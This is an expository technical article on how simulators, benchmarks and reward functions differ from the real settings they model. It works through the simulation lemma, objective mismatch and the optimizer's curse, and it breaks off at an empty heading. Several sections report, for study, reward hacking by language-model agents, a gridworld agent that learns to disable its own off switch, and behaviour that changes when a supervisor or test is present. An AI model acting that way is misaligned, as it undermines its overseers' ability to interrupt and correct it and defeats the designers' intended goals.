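# Simulators, benchmarks and reward functions, and how they differ from the world they stand for

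## What a specified environment is and what it stands for

An AI agent repeatedly observes and acts on its surroundings, which are called its environment. Few agents are trained or tested in the place where they will eventually work. A robot arm practises in a physics simulator, a program that computes how objects move. A coding agent works through a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a method for marking the results. During training, many agents also receive a reward, a number calculated from what they did using a function the designers chose.

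The simulator stands for the physical world, the benchmark for a kind of work, and the reward function for what the designers value. Each leaves things out. Simulated friction is only roughly right, benchmark tasks tend to be tidier than real ones, and a reward function usually rewards something easier to measure than what its designers want. So an agent can do well in the environment people built but fail in the one they meant it to represent. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) lists walking robots that fail outside the simulator, traffic-light controllers that cannot handle real traffic, and fatal crashes of self-driving cars.

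The *specified environment* is the environment as built: its states, observations, allowed actions, dynamics and scoring. The *intended environment* is the part of the world, or the kind of work, that the specified environment stands for.

### The decision problem in symbols

The usual model of an agent in an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which researchers write as $M=(S,A,T,R,\gamma)$:

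- $S$ is the set of states the environment can be in.
- $A$ is the set of actions open to the agent.
- $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the environment moves to state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$.
- $R(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$.
- $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A run starts in a state $s_0$ drawn from a starting distribution.

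A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. The return of one run is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step $t$ multiplied by $\gamma^t$. Returns vary from run to run because the starting state and the transitions are partly random. The value of a policy is its average return:

$$J_M(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Training is a search for a policy with a high value. Agents usually get an observation $o_t$, such as a camera image or the text a program prints, rather than the state itself, so a full description of an environment also needs a rule that turns states into observations.

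*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a toy warehouse that illustrates the parts of a specified environment. The agent moves between cells of a small grid. It earns 50 points for reaching a goal cell and loses one point per step, for at most 100 steps, without discounting. A cell on the direct route switches the agent off half the time, and the agent then stays there losing points until the run ends. A button off the direct route disables the switch. If the direct route takes 10 steps and the detour 15, a direct run returns 40 points when the switch doesn't fire and −100 when it does, so the value of the direct policy is −30. The detour always returns 35. An agent that maximises value will therefore learn to disable its own off switch. The designers wanted an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruption, so the fault is in the reward, not the agent's calculation.

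### The gap of a policy

Write $M$ for the intended environment and $\hat M$ for the specified one. The gap of a policy is its score in the specified environment minus its score in the intended one:

$$G(\pi)=J_{\hat M}(\pi)-J_M(\pi)$$

Da and colleagues define the gap this way for simulators, but allow any measure of performance in place of $J$, as long as it works the same way in the simulator and in the world. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same definition to agents that run on large general-purpose models, such as chatbots with access to software tools.

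A positive gap means that the policy performs better in the specified environment than in the world it stands for. A gap of zero doesn't show that a policy is good, since a policy that fails everywhere also has a gap of zero. The gap depends on the policy as well as the simulator, so the same simulator can be accurate enough for one policy and useless for another that relies on a detail the programmers got wrong.

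*Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) describes a recent system called Agentic RSR, in which a coding agent running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra turned video of a robot's workspace into a simulation and developed control programs inside it. The programs succeeded in simulation on 10 of 18 tasks, and 8 of those 10 also succeeded on the real robots. The gap between simulation and reality on those ten tasks is therefore 20 percentage points. The simulated success rate is 100% by construction, because the comparison includes only tasks that had already worked in simulation, so the gap gives little indication of how the other eight would have gone.

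Two different errors can hide inside one gap. The specified environment may produce the wrong events, or it may score the right events wrongly. Let $\hat R$ be the specified reward and $R$ the intended one, and write the reward in use as a superscript. Adding and subtracting one term gives

$$G(\pi)=\underbrace{J^{\hat R}_{\hat M}(\pi)-J^{R}_{\hat M}(\pi)}_{\text{scoring error}}+\underbrace{J^{R}_{\hat M}(\pi)-J^{R}_{M}(\pi)}_{\text{event error}}$$

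In the warehouse, the event error is zero because the grid is the whole world and only the reward is wrong. In a robot trial where "the cup is on the shelf" means the same thing in the simulator and the laboratory, the scoring error is zero. The two errors can also cancel, so a lenient grader in an unusually harsh simulator could produce a small gap even though neither error is zero.

### Four channels of difference

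Liu and colleagues trace the gap to four ways the environments can differ: what the agent observes, what its actions do, how the environment responds, and what earns reward. The examples below are based on theirs, except for the robot's reward, which comes from *Physical AI*.

| Channel | Robot | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | The simulator supplies the exact position of every object. A real camera gives a partial, noisy and late picture. | Benchmark requests are in clean English. Real users make typing errors and write in many languages. |
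| Actions | A simulated motor obeys at once and exactly. A real one lags and misses slightly. | The test offers a few clearly distinct tools. A real workplace has overlapping tools with confusing names. |
| Transitions | Simulated friction or mass is off, so the same push sends the object somewhere else. | A simulated service always returns a complete answer. A real one times out or returns half the data. |
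| Reward | The success test credits a part that reaches the right depth but would not hold in a real fixture. | The score counts correct answers. The operator also pays for delay and usage fees. |

Liu and colleagues take the figures for the language example from Luo and colleagues' *Lost in Execution* (2026), which tested how well models call software tools for a user. When instructions changed from English to Chinese, GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% to 28.5%, and that of Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model from China, rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often interpreted the request correctly and picked the right tool, but filled in its settings in Chinese where the software accepted only English. For a developer with Chinese-speaking users, an English test would overstate GPT-5's success rate by 15 percentage points and Qwen's by 41, and would wrongly rank Qwen above GPT-5.

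It is unclear which channel does the most harm. Liu and colleagues write that the mismatch is often most severe in transitions, but they also cite experiments in which disturbances to the reward conditions reduced performance the most. Both could be true, because a large mismatch may matter little to a policy that never depends on it. Their paper is a research agenda and does not settle the question by experiment. The channels also affect one another. For example, a motor that acts late changes what happens next, and therefore the reward.

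Besides the four, an environment has a starting distribution, the mix of situations in which runs begin, and this can also differ from the world. *Physical AI* counts this as a separate gap, which occurs when training does not cover the objects, layouts and tasks that the robot will meet. For benchmarks, it may be the most important difference.

### How simulators, benchmarks and reward functions fit

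A simulator is mainly a stand-in for $T$. Given a state and an action, it computes the next state and produces what the agent's cameras or other inputs would show. Someone must add a reward or a test of success before the simulator can be used to train or grade an agent.

A benchmark has a task sample, an interface and a grader. The task sample is the starting distribution, such as a few hundred programming problems that stand in for all the programming people do. The interface determines the agent's observations and actions by fixing what it may read and which tools it may use. The grader, which may be a program, a model or a person, supplies the reward. Many benchmarks for agents also contain a small simulator, such as a mock shop or a disposable computer, so their tasks, observations, actions, responses to those actions and rewards can all be wrong at once. A benchmark has construct validity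 to the extent that success on its sample reflects the ability it is named for.

A reward function replaces only $R$, and everything else can be real. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, give the example of social media recommendation. The users and their clicks are real, but the system optimises time on site or the probability of a click. For some users, extremist material scores well on both, and making the rest of the environment more realistic would not fix this.

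### Why people use substitutes at all

Speed is the oldest reason to use a simulator. In the 1990s some roboticists bred robot controllers by artificial evolution, which meant testing many controllers, keeping the better ones, varying them and testing again. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey did this for a wheeled robot less than six centimetres across in *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995). Each evolutionary run took 1,000 evaluations, and in the obstacle-avoidance task each evaluation consisted of two 20-second trials. A run on the physical robot would have taken about 11 hours of driving, not counting the time to put the robot back at its starting point. In simulation it took about 40 minutes on a workstation of the day. *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) put the typical run at hundreds of thousands of evaluations, which at 40 seconds each would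 take at least six weeks of continuous driving.

Every real episode also takes robot time and an operator's attention, whereas the expense of simulation is mostly in building the scenes and buying computing power. Simulation is also used for safety, because an agent that learns by trial and error will make errors. Da and colleagues give the unbearable consequences of harmful actions as a main reason why training stays inside simulators. A simulator can also create rare or dangerous situations on demand and replay them repeatedly.

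That repeatability helps science as well as training, because two agents can face exactly the same test. The real world is less repeatable; Jakobi and colleagues observe that their real robot never responded in quite the same way twice.

Designers use a reward function in place of the real goal when the goal is reached too rarely to learn from or is too vague to compute. A robot that gets a point only when it finishes assembling a cabinet may never get one, so designers reward partial progress or subtract a small amount for each step, as in the warehouse. Nobody can score "classifies any image correctly", so engineers count the mistakes on a set of images with known labels, which Rudner and Toner treat as a proxy that works well enough. They argue that such proxies are harder to find for harder tasks.

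### Training in an environment and testing in one

The same specified environment can be used for training or testing, but its errors cause different problems in each. In training, an algorithm repeatedly changes the policy to raise the score. If an error in $\hat M$ makes some behaviour look better than it is, training pushes the policy towards that behaviour. In testing, the policy stays fixed, so the error distorts the score and any decisions based on it, such as whether to release a product.

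Jakobi and colleagues saw a controller come to depend on the unrealistic precision of the simulator it was trained in. The simulator had no noise, and the controller evolved to turn exactly 90 degrees every time, which let it circle the arena indefinitely and score well. The real robot's turns were never exactly 90 degrees, so it drifted off the circuit and hit things, because the controller ignored the sensors on one side. A controller developed elsewhere and only tested in that simulator would have had no particular reason to depend on perfect turns.

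In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) used text versions of the 2017 gridworlds both to test and to train language models. In one grid, an agent that takes a shortcut loses points only when a supervisor is present, though the designers want it to avoid the shortcut regardless. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with no training on the task, averaged 28.1 points on the reward it could observe and 13.4 on a hidden score that reflects what the designers want. Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller open models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the visible reward. That reward rose, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell. They argue this happened because the models were competent enough to find a rewarded strategy immediately, and settled on it before exploring far enough to find the safe one.

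*Physical AI* points out that trials used to pick the best policy cannot also certify it. Likewise, measurements used to tune a simulator cannot show that the tuning worked. A test also needs to resemble deployment closely enough that the agent behaves the same way in both. Leike and colleagues give the example of diesel cars that ran differently when they detected an emissions test.

### Where the terms came from

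The term "reality gap" comes from the evolutionary robotics of the 1990s. In 1992 the roboticist Rodney Brooks warned that programs developed on simulated robots would almost certainly fail on real ones, because real sensors give fuzzy and sometimes wrong readings. Jakobi and colleagues tested this by evolving controllers for obstacle avoidance and light seeking in a simulator with no noise, with the noise level they had measured on the robot, or with double that level. They then scored how closely the real robot's behaviour matched the simulated behaviour, out of ten. The average scores, in the same order, were 6.2, 8 and 6.8 for obstacle avoidance and 5.6, 7.8 and 5.4 for light seeking. The scores were subjective, each condition had five runs, and the robot was unusually easy to simulate. Still, the results show that extra noise is not automatically better and that Brooks's warning was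 too strong for simple cases. Jakobi and colleagues doubted that the method would work for much more complex ones.

A second line of work started from the reward. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike and colleagues gave each environment a visible reward $R$ and a performance function $R^*$, which is hidden from the agent and represents what the designers want. (Their $R$ is $\hat R$ in the equations above, and their $R^*$ is $R$.) They call a problem one of specification if the two functions differ, and one of robustness if the functions agree but the agent must still cope with changed surroundings or adversaries. Nobody can write $R^*$ down outside a toy world, and even inside one it is somebody's approximation. In Çağatan and Zhao's version of the off-switch task, for example, the model Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned a very high hidden score of 41.3, against a visible score of −1.6, because it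 mistook the interruption cell for an object to collect and walked into it.

In 2018 Ortega, Maini and colleagues at DeepMind distinguished three specifications, which Rudner and Toner explain with a robot that has to move a mug. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, in this case the mug moved to its new place reasonably soon with nothing broken. The design specification is the formula given to the system, which might include a bonus for keeping clear of other objects and penalties for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. The revealed specification is what the robot does in operation.

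Writers disagree about what "specification" covers. Rudner and Toner limit it to the objective, while *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) also includes the training environment and the learning algorithm. The broader definition suits this subject better, because a designer who gets either the simulated friction or the reward wrong has misdescribed the task.

The split also separates two failures that can look alike from outside. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) links a mismatch between ideal and design to specification gaming, or reward hacking, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define as behaviour that meets the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. A mismatch between design and revealed behaviour is goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent learns to pursue something else even though the reward was right.

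For years the robotics and reward lines of research had little to do with each other. Liu and colleagues complain that researchers on language-model agents are rediscovering, under new names, gaps that roboticists have long studied. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) extends the gridworld design to office work by pairing five of the grids with text scenarios that pose the same safety problems in jobs such as migrating a database, deploying software and reviewing compliance.

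## How small modelling errors become large errors in predicted value

A simulator can be nearly right at every step and still give a badly wrong value for a policy, because each step starts where the last one ended. A small mistake about where an action leads puts the simulated agent in the wrong place, and the rewards it earns from then on add to the error. The *simulation lemma* limits how large the total error can get. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved the original version in 2002, while studying how an agent can efficiently explore an unfamiliar environment. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) restates it in the form below and then improves on it.

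### The simulation lemma

A fixed policy $\pi$ runs in the intended environment $M$ and in the specified environment $\hat M$. The environments have the same states, actions and discount factor, but their rewards and transitions can differ. Every reward in both lies between 0 and 1.

The reward error $\epsilon_R$ is the largest difference, in any state, between the average reward the policy earns there in $M$ and in $\hat M$. For the transition error, let $T_\pi(s'\mid s)$ be the probability that the next state is $s'$ when $\pi$ chooses the action in $s$. Then

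$$\epsilon_T=\max_s\sum_{s'}\left|T_\pi(s'\mid s)-\hat T_\pi(s'\mid s)\right|$$

This sum, the L1 distance, counts misplaced probability twice, once where it is missing and once where it is wrongly added. A model that puts 1% of the probability on the wrong next state therefore has a transition error of 0.02.

Write $V(s)$ and $\hat V(s)$ for the policy's value in the two environments when a run starts in state $s$. The classical lemma is

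$$|V(s)-\hat V(s)|\;\le\;\frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The proof starts from the fact that a state's value is the reward now plus the discounted average value of the next state. Subtracting the equation for $\hat M$ from the one for $M$, then adding and subtracting one term, gives

$$V(s)-\hat V(s)=\underbrace{R_\pi(s)-\hat R_\pi(s)}_{\text{wrong reward now}}+\underbrace{\gamma\sum_{s'}(T_\pi-\hat T_\pi)V(s')}_{\text{wrong next state}}+\underbrace{\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat T_\pi\,(V(s')-\hat V(s'))}_{\text{disagreement later on}}$$

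- The wrong reward now costs at most $\epsilon_R$.
- The wrong next state costs most when the model moves probability $\epsilon_T/2$ between the best possible state and the worst. Values run from 0 to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so this costs at most $\gamma\epsilon_T/(2(1-\gamma))$.
- Let $\Delta$ be the largest disagreement about the value of any state. The disagreement later on is then at most $\gamma\Delta$.

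So $\Delta\le\epsilon_R+\gamma\epsilon_T/(2(1-\gamma))+\gamma\Delta$, and solving for $\Delta$ gives the lemma.

With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, a policy's value is at most $1/(1-0.99)=100$. A reward error of 0.01 per step allows a value error of up to 1. A transition error of 0.02, which means 1% of probability is misplaced at each step, allows a value error of up to 99.

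The effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is roughly the number of future steps that count, here 100. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the bound on value error from transition errors grows with the square of this horizon, while the bound from reward errors grows only in proportion to it. Transition errors have the larger bound because a single wrong transition can affect every later reward.

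Reward mistakes can still be harmful. The small figure of 1 assumes a reward that is almost right in every state, but a designer who leaves out something important, as in the warehouse with the off switch, gets the reward badly wrong in particular states. At a reward error of 1, the two environments can have entirely different rewards, and the value can be off by the full 100. The mistake also has to be systematic to change the average training update. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) shows that random reward noise with an average of zero leaves that average unchanged for a standard algorithm, while a bias remains however many runs the algorithm averages over.

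### The tightest possible bound

The classical lemma overstates the effect of transition errors. If the model misplaces 1% of the probability at each step, the lemma's proof adds another 1% of the total every time, reaching 200% after 200 steps, although at most 100% can be misplaced. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap, the share of probability on which the two environments still agree. Each step preserves at least a fraction $1-\epsilon_T/2$ of it, so after $t$ steps the overlap is at least $(1-\epsilon_T/2)^t$. With 1% misplaced per step ($\epsilon_T/2 = 0.01$), the overlap after 100 steps is at least about 37%.

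Rewards on the overlapping share differ by at most $\epsilon_R$, and rewards on the rest by at most 1. Write $p=\epsilon_T/2$ for the probability misplaced at each step. Adding up the discounted differences then gives

$$|V(s)-\hat V(s)|\;\le\;\frac{\epsilon_R+\dfrac{\gamma p}{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma+\gamma p}$$

The classical bound is the same fraction without the $\gamma p$ in the denominator.

With a transition error of 0.02 and no reward error, the limit falls from 99 to about 49.7. With a reward error of 0.01 and no transition error, the limit stays at 1.

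This bound is the best possible without extra assumptions, because a two-state example reaches it. In $M$, one state gives a reward of 1 at every step, the other gives 0, and the agent never leaves the state it starts in. The model $\hat M$ is the same except that the rewarding state gives $1-\epsilon_R$, and the agent moves from it to the zero-reward state with probability $\epsilon_T/2$ per step. If that probability is 1% and the rewards are correct, the rewarding state has a value of 100 in $M$ and 50.3 in $\hat M$.

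Lobel and Parr interpret the leak as a change of discount factor. Discounting by 0.99 is equivalent to a 1% chance at each step that the run ends with no further reward. The leak adds almost another 1%, so the model behaves as if the discount factor were $0.99\times0.99=0.9801$, which cuts the effective horizon from 100 steps to about 50. The bound is symmetric, so the leak could also be in the real environment. A simulated robot that never falls would then look about twice as valuable as a real one that has a 1% chance at each step of falling and never getting up.

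| Probability misplaced per step | Classical bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 99 | 49.7 |
| 10% | 990 | 90.8 |

The tight bound is mainly useful where the classical one is absurdly large. For accurate simulators the two nearly agree, and keeping the value error below 1% of the maximum value still requires a model that misplaces no more than about 0.01% of the probability at each step. The horizon matters as much as the accuracy. If the model misplaces 1% per step, the error can reach 8% of the maximum value at a discount factor of 0.9, 50% at 0.99 and 91% at 0.999.

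### Adopting the policy that is best in the model

The lemma compares one policy in two environments, but a developer usually wants to know what happens after choosing a policy in the simulator and deploying it. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy in $M$ and $\hat\pi$ the best in $\hat M$. Since $\hat\pi$ scores at least as well as $\pi^*$ in the simulator, a little algebra gives

$$J_M(\pi^*)-J_M(\hat\pi)\;\le\;G(\hat\pi)-G(\pi^*)$$

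where $G$ is the gap of a policy, its simulated value minus its real one. If no policy's gap is larger than some number $B$ in either direction, the loss is at most $2B$. It doubles because the simulator can undervalue the best policy and overvalue the one that beats it.

Suppose simulated values are off by at most 10. Policy A is really worth 60 but scores 50 in the simulator, while policy B is really worth 41 and scores 51. A developer who trusts the simulator deploys B and loses 19 points. In the example with 1% of probability misplaced, twice 49.7 is 99.5 out of a possible 100, so the lemma promises almost nothing about the policy a developer ends up with. (Search also tends to pick out overrated policies, so large gaps at $\hat\pi$ are not just bad luck.)

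In the same inequality, only the difference between two gaps matters. A simulator that overvalues every policy by 30 points forecasts their performance badly but still ranks them correctly, so using it to choose the best policy loses no real value.

### Which errors count

The lemma is hard to use in practice because it depends on the worst error in any state, including states no one has ever observed, and Luo and colleagues note that this is hard to measure. They also give a version based on the average error on the data used to fit the model. That version needs an extra term for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data, and the limit is useful only if the two policies are very close. At a discount factor of 0.99, a Kullback–Leibler divergence between them (a standard measure of how much probability distributions differ) of about 0.00001 is enough to push the limit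 past 100, where it is uninformative.

Timor and colleagues measured how much such bounds overstate the error, using a variant for systems that move smoothly and without randomness. Across 525 combinations of system, policy and faulty model, the bound always held, but it was typically about 65 times larger than the actual error. In the least favourable cases, the two were almost equal. The variant also requires small differences between states to grow more slowly than discounting shrinks them, which means by at most about 1% per step at a discount factor of 0.99. They leave open what happens in less stable systems.

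An exact formula shows where the slack comes from. Modhe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Advantage and Value-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the lemma as an equation instead of a limit. In the notation used here,

$$G(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}d_\pi(s,a)\Big[\hat R(s,a)-R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\big(\hat T(s'\mid s,a)-T(s'\mid s,a)\big)\hat V(s')\Big]$$

where $d_\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ in the intended environment. If the policy never goes somewhere, errors there have a weight of zero. If it goes somewhere constantly, even a slight error there counts many times over. Transition errors also count only through the values of the states they confuse, so mistaking one state for another of equal value is free. And errors of opposite sign cancel.

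*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) gives the example of a room in which a television shows static. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts the agent's observations poorly, but it still gives every policy its correct value if the static affects neither the rewards nor anything the agent can do. Conversely, a model that is right 99% of the time can give a policy a very wrong value if it fails at one crucial transition that the policy learns to visit repeatedly.

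To evaluate a policy, a simulator needs to be accurate only where that policy goes, but to improve the policy, it must also be accurate elsewhere. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg et al., 2026) gives the example of a shop that keeps ordering the same quantities and selling out. The shop learns that everything in stock sold, but not whether a larger order would have sold too. If demand changes only at order sizes the shop never tries, recalibrating the simulator from the shop's own sales cannot reveal the change, and the paper proves that the cumulative loss then grows with the square of the time the system runs.

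Someone has to try the other orders, which costs money. In a simulated fleet of vending machines, when stocking mistakes were expensive and demand had shifted at many machines, deliberate experiments on a sample of machines usually earned the most. When mistakes were cheap, no strategy beat the original policy by more than a few percent.

### Good policies from inaccurate simulators

To produce the best real policy, a simulator only has to make the right action look best in each state. Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality*, call this property sim-to-real optimality. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and $\hat Q^*$ the same quantity in the simulator. The condition, when each environment has a single best policy, is

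$$\arg\max_a \hat Q^*(s,a)=\arg\max_a Q^*(s,a)\quad\text{for every state } s$$

The values themselves can be wrong, and so can the physics.

One method trains a policy in the simulator, runs it in the real environment, and then adjusts the simulator's settings to improve the real result. It was tested on a small quadcopter that had to hover at a given point, with a second copy of the simulator standing in for the real world. The training simulator began with half the correct mass, and the policy hovered in the wrong place. After the adjustments, the policy was close to optimal, but the simulated mass had settled on a value that was still wrong. That value was good enough for hovering, but the experiment gives no reason to think it would be good enough for carrying a load.

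A companion paper, *All AI Models are Wrong, but Some are Optimal* (Anand, Sawant and colleagues, 2025), gives a condition on the model's predictions that is sufficient for good decisions. For every state and action, the average value of the next state must be the same in the model as in reality, or differ by the same constant everywhere. Many models can meet this condition. Some predict a single outcome for a process that is really random, which makes them much easier to plan with.

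### Better predictions, worse decisions

Developers usually fit a model by making its predictions match recorded data. The companion paper shows how this can go wrong with a battery that buys and sells electricity. The amount stored changes by whatever the owner trades, plus a small random imbalance from the building. The model that best predicts the average change leaves out the imbalance, and it is exactly right on average. But the most profitable trades run the battery close to empty, and there are heavy penalties for going below zero. Running down to exactly zero is safe in the model, but the next random dip would take the real battery below the limit. The best policy therefore keeps a reserve, which the averaged model gives no reason to keep.

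Anand and colleagues also retuned a well-fitted model of a simulated Norwegian house with four heat pumps, using the heating bills and comfort that the model's decisions produced. Performance improved by about 9%. They think ordinary fitting works well when the task is to hold a system near a target, the dynamics are smooth and the system stays in a narrow range. It is less reliable when costs are not smooth, or when an objective such as profit sends the system across a wide range of states.

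Researchers on model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a model and uses it to choose actions, call this problem objective mismatch. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) demonstrated it on the standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. They took a learned model whose controller scored 176 and altered only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, searching for changes that hurt control without hurting prediction. The score fell to 98, while the model's fit to held-out data slightly improved. This shows that an accurate model can still control poorly, but not that ordinary training often produces such a model. They also compared 1,000 separately trained models of the same task and found no clear relation between reward and accuracy across the whole range of states, although models that were more accurate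 on data from expert runs tended to get higher reward.

One attempted remedy gave more weight to accuracy near the best known trajectory. This helped when data were scarce, but control got worse when the training data lay too close to that trajectory, because the real controller strayed into states the model had never learned. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys the research on the wider problem, which has since reappeared in learned video simulators. *World-in-World* (2025) found that visual quality alone does not guarantee success at a task in these simulators.

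Dann and colleagues build the policy into the fitting itself. They look for the simulator whose largest gap, over all the policies of interest, is as small as possible:

$$\min_{\hat M}\max_{\pi}\left|J_M(\pi)-J_{\hat M}(\pi)\right|$$

The method runs a policy rewarded for the simulator's prediction error, collects real data wherever the policy goes, refits the simulator and repeats. A comparison with ordinary fitting covered five control tasks whose initial data under-represented the difficult regions, such as contact with the ground. Errors in those regions fell by a factor of 1.55 to 2.2. For the pendulum, average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076 while error in the sensitive regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081, so a developer comparing average accuracy would have picked the wrong simulator. On the other four tasks both measures improved, which suggests that the conflict between accuracy and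 usefulness is often mild when better data are available.

They then trained policies entirely inside the learned simulators and tested them in the original environments, which were themselves physics programs. Policies trained in their simulators were nearly optimal on all four tasks, while those trained in ordinary learned simulators failed on three. The two methods also collected different data, one by seeking out prediction errors and the other by seeking reward, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the new fitting objective.

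The usual ways of fitting a model to values, including the one used in the game-playing system MuZero, do not always recover the correct model or the correct values. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) shows this and proposes corrections. A simulator tailored to one objective may also be of little use for another. Dann and colleagues consider the extreme case of a simulator that only has to get the value of the best policy right. For a row of slot machines, it needs the correct payout for the best machine and can be wrong about all the others. If the payouts then change, it doesn't help find the new best machine.

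## Why optimisation seeks out an environment's errors

The simulation lemma bounds the error in the value of any one policy. But developers deploy the policy with the highest score, and that score is usually too high, even when the errors in the scores average out to zero.

Suppose a team tests candidate policies that all have a true value of 50. Each score includes an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5, so the test isn't biased towards any candidate. On average, the highest score is about 58 among 10 candidates, about 63 among 100 and about 66 among 1,000. The winner's true value is still 50, and it scored highest only because it had the largest positive error.

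*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions, where analysts estimate the value of several options and a manager picks the one with the highest estimate. On average, that option is worth less than its estimate, even though no single estimate is biased. With normal errors of standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected overestimate for $n$ equally good options is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$. The overestimate grows slowly but without limit as $n$ increases. In the example, searching a million candidates instead of 1,000 adds about 8 points to the winner's score.

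The optimizer's curse weakens as the options' true values move further apart. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for a choice among three options whose estimates have a standard deviation of 1. If all three are worth the same, the expected disappointment is 0.85. If their true values are 1 apart, it is 0.54, and the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time. If they are 3 apart, it is 0.07. Because of a faulty simulation, the original paper gave the middle figure as 0.22, which overstated how quickly the curse fades.

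Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each score as evidence and combine it with a prior expectation. If true values vary around an average $m$ with standard deviation $\tau$, and both the values and the errors are normal, the best estimate of a candidate's value is

$$m+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(\text{score}-m)$$

With $m=50$ and $\tau=\sigma=5$, a score of 66 shrinks to 58. In the example above, where the candidates don't differ, it shrinks to 50.

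The correction lowers expectations, but it changes the decision only when some scores are noisier than others. A reader commenting on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online introduction to the subject, gives the example of ten boxes of gold coins. One is accurately labelled 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels range from 36 to 60 and could be wrong by about 20 either way. Someone who takes the box marked 60 gets 45 coins, five fewer than if they had taken the box marked 50.

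### The same bias in a simulator

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, carried the idea over to robots. A developer rarely knows a robot's exact masses, friction and delays, so suppose the developer draws these settings, $\xi$, from a distribution of plausible values. Let $J(\pi,\xi)$ be the value of policy $\pi$ in a simulator with settings $\xi$, and $J(\pi)$ its average over the whole distribution. The developer can only run $n$ simulators, and trains on the average over those, $\hat J_n(\pi)$. The *simulation optimisation bias* is

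$$b_n=\mathbb{E}\left[\max_\pi \hat J_n(\pi)\right]-\max_\pi J(\pi)$$

It compares the score the developer sees after training, averaged over possible draws of the $n$ simulators, with the highest true value any policy could have.

The bias is never negative. In any draw, the highest score is at least as high as the score of any particular policy, including the policy $\pi^*$ that is truly best. Averaging over draws preserves the inequality:

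$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_\pi \hat J_n(\pi)\right]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\left[\hat J_n(\pi^*)\right]=J(\pi^*)$$

The maximum is a convex function, so this is a case of Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function's values is at least its value at the average.

For example, suppose policy A scores 60 with a heavy load and 40 with a light one, and policy B does the reverse. If the loads are equally likely, both policies have a true average score of 50. A developer who trains in one randomly chosen simulator always sees a best score of 60, a bias of 10. With two randomly chosen simulators, the loads differ half the time, and both policies then average 50. The rest of the time the best score is still 60, so the average best score is 55 and the bias falls to 5.

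Nobody can compute the bias directly, because that would mean finding the best policy for the full distribution. Muratore and colleagues built a stopping test around a related quantity that they could estimate:

1. Train a candidate policy on one set of simulators.
2. Draw several fresh sets, and train a reference policy on each, starting from the candidate.
3. Run the candidate against each reference policy in the simulators that the reference was trained on, with identical starting positions and noise.
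4. Average the candidate's shortfalls and calculate an upper confidence limit.
5. Stop if the limit is below a chosen threshold. Otherwise, repeat with more simulators.

The reference policies are tested on the same simulations they were trained on, so the average shortfall overstates how far the candidate is from the best policy. In expectation, the overstatement is exactly the simulation optimisation bias, so a small shortfall implies a small bias. The method takes a lot of computation because most of the simulated experience goes into policies that nobody will deploy.

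Policies trained in a single simulator solved two tasks in simulation, balancing a ball on a plate and a pole on a cart, but failed in all but two trials on real devices. Policies from the new method mostly worked, as did those from an older method that also varied the simulator but had no such test. The experiment therefore supports varying the simulator (domain randomisation) more than it supports the stopping rule. The guarantee also assumes that the real robot resembles a draw from the same distribution. If every simulator leaves out the same physical effect, the candidate and reference policies can all exploit the omission, and the test will not detect it.

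### Chance errors and systematic flaws

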